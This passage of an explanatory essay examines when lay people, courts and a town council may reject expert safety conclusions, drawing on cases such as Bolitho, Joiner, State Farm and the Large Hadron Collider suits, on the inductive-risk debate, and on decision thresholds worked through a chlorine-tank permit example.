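| 2,4,5-T | Yes, workers often couldn't follow the directions | Unproven for the workers' illnesses |
| Cumbrian sheep | Yes, the caesium stayed in the grass | Farmers lost income, but later estimates of the risk to consumers were low |
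| 737 MAX | Yes | Yes |
| Space Shuttle | Yes | Yes |
| Nimrod | Yes | Yes |
| MMR | No | No |
| Breast implants | Partly, since the makers had too little evidence | Not the diseases that juries blamed, but a rare cancer later |

In the first five cases, the false premise was about how people worked, what a place or machine was like, or how often something had failed before. Farm workers, pilots and mechanics knew some of these things from experience, and Feynman and Haddon-Cave could find out others by asking or reading records. Outsiders didn't need a better theory of the experts' own subject in any of the five cases. Even the mistake about caesium was about whether the hills had enough clay, not how clay behaves. By Grundmann's test, most of these reasons for doubting the experts are domain-independent, so people who accept preemption could have used them too.

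The parents and the juries also began with something they could observe, an illness that followed an injection or an operation. But they needed to know whether the illness was more common among people who had had the injection or operation than among people who hadn't, and no amount of experience with one patient can show that. They lacked a control group, which is the flaw that mock jurors are best at noticing in experiments, though it is probably harder to notice when the evidence is a sick child.

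The experts' replies also differed, and people could see this at the time. Researchers answered the fears about MMR and implants with studies designed to test them. NASA's officials answered a list of failed rockets with a remark about philosophy, and Boeing answered a question about its software by pointing to an old checklist. A reply that avoids the premise does not prove the premise false. The pesticides committee had a fair point about the union's evidence of harm, though that point did not settle whether workers could follow the directions.

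### Why famous cases are a bad sample

Outsiders were right in five of these seven cases, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often they are right in general, because people remember disputes in which something dramatic happened. Someone may also have wrongly doubted a premise in the safety case of an aircraft that landed safely, with no public inquiry or book to record it.

Historians' choice of cases can make doubters seem right far more often than they are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 doubts about safety conclusions are justified, and that historians write about 60% of the justified doubts, because a disaster follows, and 2% of the mistaken ones, because the scare itself does damage. They will describe 30 justified doubts and 19 mistaken ones. A reader of their books would think that doubters are right 61% of the time, when the true figure is 5%.

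Hindsight also makes flaws look easier to find than they were. Feynman and Haddon-Cave both started work after a disaster had shown them where to look. Hamlin writes that it is easy, 30 years later, to point to risks that are now obvious. Army Technology reported that the Nimrod team's leader accepted afterwards that his team should not have graded the chance of an explosion in that part of the aircraft as "improbable". By then he was considering only one of the many hazards in the safety case. The farm workers, the sheep farmers and the American pilots are better evidence that outsiders can find a false premise in time, because they spoke up before the outcome was known.

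A fairer test would take every objection a regulator received in a given year and follow them all for decades. No such study exists for these seven fields. Benjamin and colleagues come closer to a fair sample, but they test experts' estimates instead of outsiders' objections. They compare those estimates with whole histories of flights and reactors, including the uneventful ones. They count three accidents with melted cores in about 15,000 years of reactor operation, or one per 5,000 years. The first full study of reactor risk had predicted one per 20,000 years. The early Atlas rockets were about three times as likely to fail as their known risks implied, and the early Soyuz family about ten times. There was almost no difference for the Delta rocket, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier model.

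These figures give a lay assessor reason to suspect that the estimated risk of a new and complicated system is several times too low, even if she can't find a flaw in the argument. They don't support assuming an error as large as NASA's, whose estimate of 1 in 100,000 was more than 8,000 times too low by the agency's own later estimate.

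## When may a judge reject an expert's opinion?

Judges are lay assessors who usually can't suspend judgment. When experts disagree about a drug or a dam, a judge has to decide for one side and give reasons that a higher court can check. Courts have made rules about when to reject an expert's opinion. Some of these rules help judges find the truth. Others protect the people in the case or leave the decision to somebody else, so a judge may have to accept an opinion she doubts.

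### The Bolitho case

Under the Bolam test, a rule from 1957, an English doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept what he did as proper, even if other doctors disagree. In 1997, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered when a judge could find such a body of doctors unreasonable.

*Bolitho V. City and Hackney Health Authority* (Spencer, 1998) describes the case of two-year-old Patrick Bolitho, who was in a London hospital with croup in January 1984. Early one afternoon he turned white and struggled to breathe. The ward sister called a senior doctor, who said she would come but didn't. Patrick recovered, but the same thing happened at two o'clock. This time the doctor said she had asked a junior to go, but the junior's pager had flat batteries. Half an hour later, Patrick's breathing and then his heart stopped. He suffered severe brain damage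 and later died.

The health authority admitted that a doctor should have come. But only intubation (putting a tube down the windpipe) would have prevented the cardiac arrest, and the senior doctor testified that she wouldn't have intubated Patrick even if she had been there. The trial judge believed her, so he had to decide whether that choice would have been negligent too. Five experts for the family said any competent doctor would have intubated after the second episode. Three experts for the defence said the nurses' description didn't fit a child gradually running out of oxygen, so intubation would not have been appropriate.

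The family's barrister argued that the defence experts were illogical, because a third episode was foreseeable and the tube was the safe option. The judge said that this argument appealed to him "as a layman" but that accepting it would mean substituting his own views for those of the medical experts, and he found for the health authority.

In 1997 the House of Lords agreed with him. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a judge may reject a professional opinion if it is "not capable of withstanding logical analysis", but that this would be rare. The experts need to have weighed the risks against the benefits, and in Patrick's case they had. Intubation would have meant anaesthetising and ventilating a small child, which has its own dangers.

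The family's five experts knew about those dangers too. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in a Singapore law journal, objects that the judge would not have been acting as an uneducated layman if he had agreed with them. In other kinds of case, judges routinely choose between competing witnesses.

This is a good objection if the aim is to find out what doctors should do for the next child. But courts use the Bolam test to decide whether a doctor was negligent, and a doctor who follows one of two respectable practices can be mistaken without being careless. A council that wants to know whether a tank is safe isn't deciding whether to blame the engineer, so it doesn't need to find his opinion indefensible before rejecting it.

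Spencer suggests another way to help families like Patrick's, which is to resolve the unknown facts about the patient's condition in the family's favour. Nobody knows what the doctor would have found if she had examined Patrick, and that is her fault. In a similar old English case, a jeweller refused to return a jewel that a chimney sweep had brought him to value, and the judge told the jury to assume it was of the finest quality unless the jeweller produced it. Spencer's approach might not make the court's guess more accurate, but it would stop a hospital from benefiting from its own failure.

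### Opinions that fail the test

Judges sometimes reject professional opinion. In *Hucks v Cole* (1968), a doctor knew that a patient's septic spots contained organisms that could cause blood poisoning, but he didn't give her penicillin. Several distinguished doctors said they would have done the same. The Court of Appeal still found him negligent, because he had knowingly run a grave risk that he could have avoided easily and cheaply, and the reasons for running it did not stand up to analysis. Lord Browne-Wilkinson's other example was about solicitors. *The Bolam Test Lives On* points out that judges are lawyers themselves and probably feel better able to criticise lawyers than doctors.

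*Trumping Bolam* (Mulheron, 2010) collects later examples. In one, a hospital discharged a patient who had chest pain, several risk factors for heart disease and a poor result on an exercise test. The patient died of a cardiac arrest shortly afterwards. The judge held that the expert opinion supporting the discharge was not logically sustainable, because the balance of risks and benefits overwhelmingly favoured a further scan.

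In both medical cases, the danger was known and there was an obvious precaution. The judges could compare the risks the experts described with the reasons for accepting them, so they did not need their own theory of infection or heart disease.

The House of Lords did not address which risks doctors must tell patients about. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, whatever other doctors normally disclose. How much a risk matters to a patient is partly a question of values, on which doctors have no special authority.

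### The chance to reply

Even when an opinion looks illogical, the expert may have an answer. Mulheron describes a 2006 case about a child with a device that drained fluid from his brain. The device became blocked, and his GP failed to ask the questions that might have revealed this. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because nobody had asked the medical experts whether the GP's approach was logical. The court couldn't reject their evidence as illogical until they had addressed that question.

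The UK Supreme Court turned this idea into a general rule for civil trials in *TUI UK Ltd v Griffiths* (2023). Peter Griffiths fell ill on an all-inclusive holiday in Turkey and sued the travel company. His expert, the microbiologist Hugh Pennington, concluded that contaminated food or drink from the hotel had probably caused the illness. The company presented no expert evidence and chose not to cross-examine him. Its barrister criticised the report at the end of the trial, for example because it didn't explain why Pennington had ruled out a burger at Birmingham airport and a meal in a local town. The trial judge agreed that the report had too many gaps and dismissed the claim.

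The Supreme Court unanimously held that the trial had been unfair. A party that wants the court to reject a witness's evidence on an important point must normally challenge the witness about it in cross-examination. Pennington might have explained, if anyone had asked, that Griffiths had eaten nearly all his meals at the hotel and only two elsewhere. The judgment gives seven situations in which the rule may not apply:

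1. The disputed point is minor.
2. A witness's account of the facts is so incredible that no explanation could save it.
3. The expert makes a bare assertion, with no reasoning to support it.
4. The report has an obvious mistake, for instance because it is illogical or contradicts itself.
5. The facts turn out to be different from those the expert assumed.
6. The expert has already had a fair chance to respond, for example to focused written questions.
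7. The report breaks the court's rules for expert reports, depending on how serious the failure is.

A judge could reject the chlorine report under the fourth exception because it contradicts itself about the night shift, without hearing from the engineer. But the engineer did have an answer, and asking him takes a few minutes, so a council should ask him even when a court wouldn't have to. The third exception doesn't cover the weak inference from the valve's two-year record, because the UK Supreme Court distinguishes inadequate reasoning from no reasoning. The engineer would need a chance to defend that inference before a judge could reject it.

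The court justified the rule partly on grounds of fairness. An expert has a reputation to protect, and a claimant who hears an objection only at the end of a trial can't call the expert to answer it. The court also reasoned that a judge is more likely to assess the evidence correctly after hearing the expert's answer. Hardwig thought a layperson should let the expert dismiss an objection. The English rule defers to the expert less, because the judge decides whether the answer is good enough.

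Expert witnesses have to give reasons as well as conclusions. The judgment quotes an earlier judge's summary: "If the reasons stand up the opinion does, if not, not." This rule suits a trial, where the other side needs reasons it can test, but it is too strong as a claim about truth. The nurses who recognised infections in babies were right before they could explain why.

### Gaps between data and opinion

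American judges can stop a jury from hearing an expert. The leading case on weak expert reasoning is the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, a Georgia electrician, developed lung cancer after working with transformer fluid, some of which was contaminated with chemicals called PCBs. He had also smoked for about eight years. His experts testified that PCBs had probably contributed to the cancer.

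They relied partly on experiments in which infant mice developed cancer. The mice had received massive injected doses of PCBs and had developed a different cancer from Joiner's. He also cited four studies of people:

- A study of Italian factory workers found more lung cancer deaths than expected, but its authors saw no grounds for blaming exposure at the plant.
- A study of workers at a PCB plant found a small increase that was not statistically significant.
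- A study of Norwegian cable workers found a significant increase, but concerned mineral oil and did not mention PCBs.
- A study of Japanese patients also found a significant increase, but they had eaten toxic rice oil and been exposed to several other possible causes of cancer.

The trial judge excluded the experts' testimony, and the Supreme Court held that she was entitled to. A court doesn't have to admit an opinion that is connected to the data only by the expert's say-so, and it may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. A careful reader could notice most of these gaps without knowing any toxicology. Joiner's lawyers also answered the criticism of the mouse studies badly, by arguing as if the only issue were whether animal studies can ever support an expert's opinion.

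Justice Stevens, who dissented on this point, objected that the trial judge had dismissed the studies one at a time, while the experts had relied on all of them together. If four independent studies each double the odds that a chemical causes cancer, together they multiply the odds by 16, even though none is convincing alone. But a study that has nothing to do with PCBs leaves the odds unchanged. If only the Italian and PCB-plant studies counted, and each doubled the odds, together they would multiply the odds by four.

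The ruling did not establish that PCBs are harmless. In 2013, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed them as a cause of cancer in humans, mainly because of evidence linking them to melanoma, a skin cancer. The Supreme Court held only that this judge had not abused her discretion by excluding the testimony, so another judge might have let a jury hear the same experts.

Justice Breyer, who agreed with the ruling, acknowledged that judges are not scientists and encouraged them to appoint independent experts. That is sensible advice, because judges in one experiment were no more likely to admit a sound study than a flawed one.

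A 2023 amendment to Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence clarified what a judge must find before admitting expert testimony. The party offering the expert must show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony rests on enough data and reliable methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the reporter to the committee that wrote the amendment, explains that these requirements already existed, but many courts had been ignoring them and leaving juries to weigh the flaws in the testimony.

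The reporter also proposed banning experts from overstating their conclusions, after finding that forensic experts had done so in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases. The Justice Department opposed the ban, and committee members feared endless arguments about words such as "definitely". The committee settled for a note saying that forensic experts should not claim complete certainty if their methods are subjective.

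### Government agencies

Courts apply different rules when the expert is a government agency with legal power to make the decision. In the United States, courts decide for themselves whether the law gives an agency the power to act, but they may not overturn its action just because it seems unwise (Bolinder, 2026).

Judges can reject an expert agency's reasoning when it is bad enough. In 1981 the US road safety agency cancelled a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency said it couldn't reliably predict that seatbelt use would rise by even five percentage points, because manufacturers planned to install automatic belts that drivers could detach. Insurers sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency's explanation fails if it ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts the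 evidence or is "so implausible" that neither a difference of opinion nor the agency's expertise could explain it.

The agency's explanation had two main faults. If drivers would detach the belts, the agency could have required airbags instead, but it never discussed this option. It also overlooked inertia. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it. Anyone who has driven a car can follow both points. But the Court left it to the agency's expertise to decide whether surveys of people who already had automatic belts applied to other drivers. Four of the nine justices thought the agency's explanation of the detachable belts was adequate.

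During the case, lawyers suggested reasons for not requiring airbags. The Court refused to consider them because the agency had not given those reasons when it made its decision. The Court sent the matter back so the agency could address the criticism in a new decision.

Earlier the same month, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the Court had accepted a premise that sounds much less plausible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed that a sealed underground store for nuclear waste would never leak, although nobody had built one. The Court noted that the commission had discussed the uncertainty and had overstated the danger elsewhere, by assuming that all the radioactive gases in spent fuel would escape before the store was sealed. It also said that judges should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

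This deference is hard to justify by the reliability of experts' intuition. Experts at the frontiers of science have had little chance to learn from their mistakes, so their intuition deserves less trust than usual under Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Better reasons for deference are that judges would probably do even worse and that Congress gave the decision to the commission.

The Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about environmental reviews of federal projects. A lower court had blocked an 88-mile railway in Utah because the review said too little about the extra oil drilling and refining the railway would cause. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision Limits NEPA Review Scope*. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) says the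 majority held that agencies deserve "substantial deference" about what a review covers, though it is unclear whether this is a new standard. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds that a court doesn't always have to cancel the approval while the agency fixes a flawed review.

### Reasons of truth, fairness and authority

| Rule | When a judge may reject the expert's view | Main reason for the limit |
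|---|---|---|
| *Bolitho* | It can't withstand logical analysis | Following a respectable practice is not careless |
| *Griffiths* | The expert has had a chance to answer, or an exception applies | Trials should be fair, and the answer may be good |
| *Joiner* and Rule 702 | Its supporters can't show that it follows reliably from enough data | Juries should still hear reliable experts |
| *State Farm* | The agency ignored a major issue, contradicted the evidence or gave a reason that expertise can't explain | The law gives the decision to the agency |
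| *Baltimore Gas* and *Seven County* | It is unreasonable even after extra deference | Judges know less, and the law gives the decision to the agency |

Only some of these reasons would matter to someone who just wants to know whether the tank is safe. She would want the engineer's answer to her objection, because it might show that she was wrong, but she would not care whether Congress had given the decision to an agency or whether the engineer deserved blame. So a court's refusal to overrule an expert can be weak evidence that the expert is right. The councillors want to know whether the tank is safe, but they also act for a public body, so they owe the company a fair hearing.

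### Lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American involvement in the Large Hadron Collider until further safety reviews were done. They feared it would make black holes or other objects that could destroy the Earth. The judge dismissed the case that September. The United States had paid for less than a tenth of the collider and did not control it, so the environmental law the two men relied on did not apply. An appeals court dismissed Wagner's appeal in 2010, because a speculative fear did not give him the right to sue and an order against the US government would not have stopped CERN.

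Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave more attention to the reasoning. A German citizen living in Zurich argued that her government had a constitutional duty to protect her life by acting against the experiments. In February 2010, the court declined to take up her complaint because she had not coherently explained how the disaster could happen. A general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. To cast reasonable doubt on established science, she had to address the evidence against her view and argue at an adequate technical level. The size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from this, because otherwise people could block any research project by predicting a terrible enough outcome.

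The last point is good and resembles Ord and colleagues' reply about the dropped pencil. It is also fair to demand a technical argument from someone who claims that an experiment is dangerous, because that claim needs evidence. The same demand would be unfair to someone who only pointed out a contradiction in a safety report, which requires no knowledge of physics. But that person would not have shown any danger, so she might still lose in court. None of these rulings was a finding that the collider was safe.

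### Johnson's two tests

Johnson thinks courts can and should examine such risks, but that their usual methods don't suit risks of this kind. In 1997, a court used calculated costs and probabilities when it refused to stop NASA from launching the Cassini spacecraft with 32.8 kilograms of plutonium on board. This method doesn't work if the calculation is more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. In 1946, an appeals court took the opposite approach to coal mining that threatened a railway, and declared that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would prohibit any activity that could kill someone, including running trains.

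Johnson proposes that judges look instead at the experts' incentives and culture and at the complexity of their argument. A long argument involves many choices of data and assumptions, and bias can influence each one, whereas no amount of bias would make anyone believe that 2 + 2 = 5. All five members of CERN's 2008 safety group worked in its theory division. Steven Giddings, who co-wrote the main paper behind their report, was expecting a visiting position there.

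Johnson also shows that the assurances grew stronger as they passed through CERN. The paper found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", the safety group found "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then called the group's report "proof" of safety. A magazine reported in 2007 that CERN officials had instructions to say the probability of a disaster was zero rather than very small. A judge can notice this kind of overstatement without knowing any physics, and it resembles a forensic expert's claim to never make errors.

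Almost every large experiment would fail this test, because the people who understand a new machine usually want to use it and their safety arguments are usually complicated. If 95% of safe experiments and 99% of dangerous ones failed, failing would multiply the odds of danger by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Failure can therefore give a judge reason to put less weight on the experts' assurances, but it is hardly any evidence of danger. The physicists would themselves die if their experiment destroyed the planet, so they are more likely to overlook a danger than to accept one knowingly.

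Judging an argument by its complexity can also mislead. The black hole argument is long partly because it has backup layers, which make it stronger. A judge should instead ask how many steps all have to be correct. She could also appoint outside experts, as Breyer advised. Johnson doubts that any particle physicist is truly independent of CERN, but people in neighbouring fields may be able to help. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga, for example, published an argument that the black hole danger could not be ruled out, and Giddings and Mangano replied to some of his points but not all.

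Johnson's second test compares what scientists say about their own experiment with what they say about risk elsewhere. Stephen Hawking called the collider "absolutely safe", but he had also written that today's physics might one day seem as ridiculous as the idea that the world rests on a tower of turtles. The physicist Lisa Randall called the risk of dangerous black holes "essentially nonexistent". But when she wrote about the financial crisis, she warned that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest, and that even unlikely events need attention if their effects would be large enough.

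This comparison takes little expertise, and it can reveal a double standard. But the two situations may differ in ways that justify different answers. The Earth has survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays, and a future revolution in physics wouldn't change that. The financial products that caused the crisis, by contrast, were new. And if Randall's two positions do conflict, she may have been too cautious about banks rather than too relaxed about colliders.

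A lawyer can also search through decades of a scientist's books and interviews for one embarrassing sentence. The comparison is therefore better used to question the scientist than to reject her opinion, and under the *Griffiths* rule an English court would normally have to let her answer. Randall has already answered in part, writing that she was confident about relying on experts on the collider but recognised the limits of doing so and didn't "quite know how to address them".

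## When is doubt about the reasoning enough to withhold approval?

The councillor has to vote on the permit even if she can't settle whether the tank is safe. She may reasonably vote no while thinking the engineer is probably right, because approving an unsafe tank can do far more harm than refusing a safe one.

### How high a risk is too high

Let B be the benefit of approving a safe tank and L the average loss from approving an unsafe one, both compared with refusing. If p is the probability that the tank is unsafe, approval is better than refusal only if:

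(1 − p)B > pL

Rearranging gives:

p < B/(B + L)

L is an average because many unsafe tanks never leak. Suppose one in ten has a serious leak during the permit, and each leak does 160B of harm. The average harm is then 16B. An unsafe tank still supplies chlorine worth B, so the net loss, L, is 15B.

With these figures, the council should approve only if the risk is below 1/16, or 6.25%. The councillor first estimated the risk at 5%, so she would have approved. Her first colleague's objection raised her estimate to 9.5%, so she should now refuse, although she still thinks the tank is more than 90% likely to be safe. The table shows how the answer changes with L, and includes the 19% risk she estimated after confirming a flaw.

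| L compared with B | Highest acceptable risk | At 5% | At 9.5% | At 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 5 times | 17% | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| 15 times | 6.25% | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| 30 times | 3.2% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The colleague's objection changes the decision only if L is between about 9.5 and 19 times B, and a weaker objection might not change it even in that range. In a field where experts often explain good judgments badly, a confirmed flaw raised the risk only to 5.6%, still below the 6.25% threshold.

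Doctors have used the same formula since the 1970s to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Because people find it hard to put numbers on harms and benefits, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest using it in reverse, starting with the probability of illness and working out how much worse wrongly withholding treatment would have to be than wrongly giving it. For example, a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if wrongly withholding them would be at least about 16 times (0.94/0.06) as bad as wrongly giving them. Nixon and colleagues doubt that it would be that much worse, so they recommend waiting. The councillor can similarly ask whether approving an unsafe tank would be more than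 9.5 times as bad as refusing a safe one. She should answer before she hears the objection, or she may choose a ratio that gives the result she wants.

### Inductive risk

Chemistry can help to predict how many people a leak would injure, but not how much benefit would justify that risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make judgments of this kind whenever they accept a claim:

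1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Scientists make value judgments as part of their work when they decide how much evidence is enough. For example, we should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

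The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists also take this risk earlier, when they choose methods and classify data. Her main example is a 1978 Dow Chemical study of rats fed dioxin, the contaminant in the herbicide 2,4,5-T. Three groups of pathologists examined the same liver slides and counted different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists in the third group couldn't agree, so they took majority votes. Their count led Maine to relax its limits on dioxin.

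Classing every doubtful growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer than classing them all as cancer. The first policy risks harm to the public, and the second risks needless costs to industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists wouldn't have solved the problem, because the two higher doses visibly damaged the liver and most of the doubtful growths were in the groups given those doses.

The rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer. This could mean that small doses are harmless, but each group had only 50 rats. If the dose gave cancer to one extra rat in 100, a group would still have a roughly 60% chance (0.99<sup>50</sup>) of no extra cases. Countries that assumed that small doses are harmless set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not.

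The engineer may have made similar choices. If the valve stuck twice and an operator freed it by hand, the engineer had to decide whether to count those incidents as failures. A councillor who wants to understand the engineer's figure should ask how he treated the doubtful cases.

Calling something "safe" combines an estimate of its risk with a judgment that the risk is acceptable. American drug law doesn't define the word. According to *Benefit–Risk Assessment in the Regulation of Pharmaceuticals*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks, since almost no drug is harmless. That comparison depends partly on what people care about. Under a formula in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), if one patient minds the harms of treatment, relative to those of the disease, twice as much as another patient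 does, the first needs to be twice as likely to have the disease before treatment is worthwhile. Two patients with the same test result can therefore reasonably make different choices.

Technical training gives the engineer no special authority over this judgment, and being elected doesn't ensure that council members will judge well. People who live beside the tank bear most of the risk, while customers all over town share the benefit, so the council should consult both groups. Chaudhuri and Lo similarly say that medical regulators should consider patients' preferences.

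### Should experts only report probabilities?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first premise. He thought scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. Suppose tests on a sample make it quite probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be probable enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. Any single verdict on the batch will then be wrong for either the vet or the doctor, but each can make the right decision if the scientist gives them the probability.

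Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a 99% probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and so has again decided that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that his view faced great difficulties, one being that physics books state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

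Douglas answers Jeffrey on more practical grounds. By the time a regulator receives a probability, the pathologists have already decided what to do with the doubtful slides, and the regulator may never learn how they decided. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

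The council can accept the engineer's analysis and still refuse the permit, without settling whether Jeffrey or Rudner is right. If Jeffrey is right, the engineer should give a probability and let the council decide whether the tank is safe enough. If Rudner is right, the engineer's verdict already reflects his own view of how bad a leak would be, which the councillors may not share.

### Standards that society has already set

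The engineer could reply that society has already decided how much risk to accept. American regulators, for example, have allowed a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million from chemicals that damage DNA. In drug trials, researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. *When the Alpha is the Omega* (Kennedy-Shaffer, 2017) defends this much-criticised cutoff as a useful tool that became central to the FDA's decisions. With a fixed standard, companies know in advance what they have to show, and officials can less easily invent a stricter one for applicants they dislike.

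But a single standard can fit particular cases badly. Half of the chance results in that 5% favour the drug, so an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what this chance should be for 25 deadly diseases if regulators wanted to minimise the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. The best figure was about 24–28% for pancreatic cancer, which they treat as terminal and without an existing therapy, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. The usual standard was therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

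The councillor could also answer more simply that she accepts society's limit, but that the report doesn't show the tank is within it. Her objection about the night shift is about the evidence, so it would be just as strong even if the council had no say over how much risk to allow.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what should happen when a safety argument fails. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 355*, the FDA must refuse a new drug if the company's tests "do not show that such drug is safe" or if there is too little information to tell. The FDA doesn't have to show that the drug is dangerous. An unsound safety argument is therefore enough to block approval, unless other evidence shows that the drug is safe.

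For dietary supplements, by contrast, the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 342* says the government "shall bear the burden of proof on each element" when it claims in court that a supplement is unsafe. *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* explains that the FDA generally doesn't act until something goes wrong with a product on the market. So a supplement can usually stay on sale even if its maker's argument for safety contradicts itself. New ingredients are a partial exception, because the government can win by proving that there is too little information to provide reasonable assurance of safety.

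A reader who finds the same contradiction in a drug application and a supplement maker's report may therefore be right to keep the drug off the market but leave the supplement on it, even if the contradiction is equally weak evidence of danger in both cases.

The water company's case is less clear because it wants to renew an existing permit. If the law treats renewal as a new application, the company must show that the tank is safe. If the law treats refusal as revoking the existing permit, the council may need evidence of danger. American drug law takes a middle course. To withdraw a drug's approval on safety grounds, the FDA needs either evidence that the drug is unsafe or new evidence that undermines the original case for its safety. Finding a flaw in the original application may not be enough.

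It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company when it can get the evidence most easily, as it can with its own staff rota. The burden of proof also affects what companies submit. Suppose a drug trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion. If more than 5% of ineffective drugs pass, a company can expect to make money by testing a drug it knows is ineffective. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) therefore recommends limiting the pass rate for ineffective drugs to about a quarter of the ratio of trial cost to approval revenue, or 1.25% in this example. Similarly, a council that approves contradictory reports gives companies little reason to write better ones.

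However, this rule can block projects that are worth the risk. If L is only five times B, a 9.5% risk is low enough to approve, but a council that insists on a sound argument would still have to refuse. The rule is easiest to defend when the company can repair its argument quickly.

### The costs of refusing

*Drug Regulation and the Inductive Risk Calculus* (2017) points out that regulators who reject a good drug deny patients a useful treatment. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine because of a mistaken fear helped measles return. Refusing the chlorine permit could also make people ill, because water companies use chlorine to kill germs in drinking water and this company may not have another disinfectant ready.

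B should include this protection. If that makes B three times as large and the average harm from an unsafe tank stays the same, the highest acceptable risk rises from 1/16 to 3/16, or about 19%. The councillor should then approve the tank at a risk of 9.5%.

In the earlier example of 1,000 tanks, the first colleague objected to 266 reports on safe tanks and 28 on unsafe ones. If the council refused all 294 permits, it would turn down more than nine safe tanks for every unsafe one. If L is 15 times B, refusing them would be worthwhile, because it would prevent losses worth 420B and give up benefits worth 266B. If L is five times B, it would prevent losses of only 140B and do more harm than good.

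Officials have a reason to overlook the safe tanks they refuse, because a council that refuses one is unlikely to face an inquiry. Similarly, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that the FDA worries far too much about approving bad drugs compared with rejecting good ones, partly because it wants to avoid blame. People harmed by an approved drug can often be identified, but a patient who dies waiting for a drug may never know that it would have helped.

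Viscusi and Zeckhauser add that regulators are too averse to uncertain risks. Suppose one drug is known to harm 1% of patients, while another is equally likely to harm 2% or none. The expected harm to the first patients is the same, but if the second drug turns out to be harmful, doctors can stop using it. This is a good argument when harm appears gradually and people can reverse the decision, but it doesn't justify risking a large chlorine leak, since the first sign of trouble might be the leak itself.

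### Between approval and refusal

The council often has better options than an immediate yes or no, such as commissioning a second assessment. Suppose the risk is 9.5%, L is 15 times B, and an independent inspector passes 95% of safe tanks and 10% of unsafe ones. If the tank passes, the risk falls to about 1.1% and the council can approve it. If it fails, the risk rises to about 65% and the council should refuse.

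Approving the tank immediately has an expected loss of 0.52B, and refusing it gains nothing. Waiting for the inspection has an expected gain of about 0.72B, minus the cost of the inspection and the benefit lost during the delay. A month's delay loses less than 1% of the benefit of a ten-year permit. The inspection would have been worthwhile even at the original 5% risk, when it would have raised the expected gain from 0.2B to 0.83B. However, it would be worthless if the inspector passed every tank.

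Asking the company for a better argument may be cheaper still. The FDA does something similar under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 314.125 Refusal to approve an application* (2012), sending a drug company a letter that explains why it can't approve the application and letting the company ask for a hearing before the refusal becomes final. The council should say in advance what would satisfy it, such as a rota with a named operator for every night. Otherwise the company might remove the contradiction from the report without changing the night shift, or opponents might keep asking for more evidence until the project fails.

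The council could also approve the tank with conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) allows the FDA to approve some drugs for serious illnesses with restrictions on their use, and to withdraw them later through a set procedure. The council might require an automatic shut-off valve, which would reduce the chance of a serious leak, or a smaller store of chlorine, which would reduce the harm. If a smaller store cut L from 15 times B to five times B, the highest acceptable risk would rise to about 17%, and the council could approve the tank while still estimating the risk at 9.5%.

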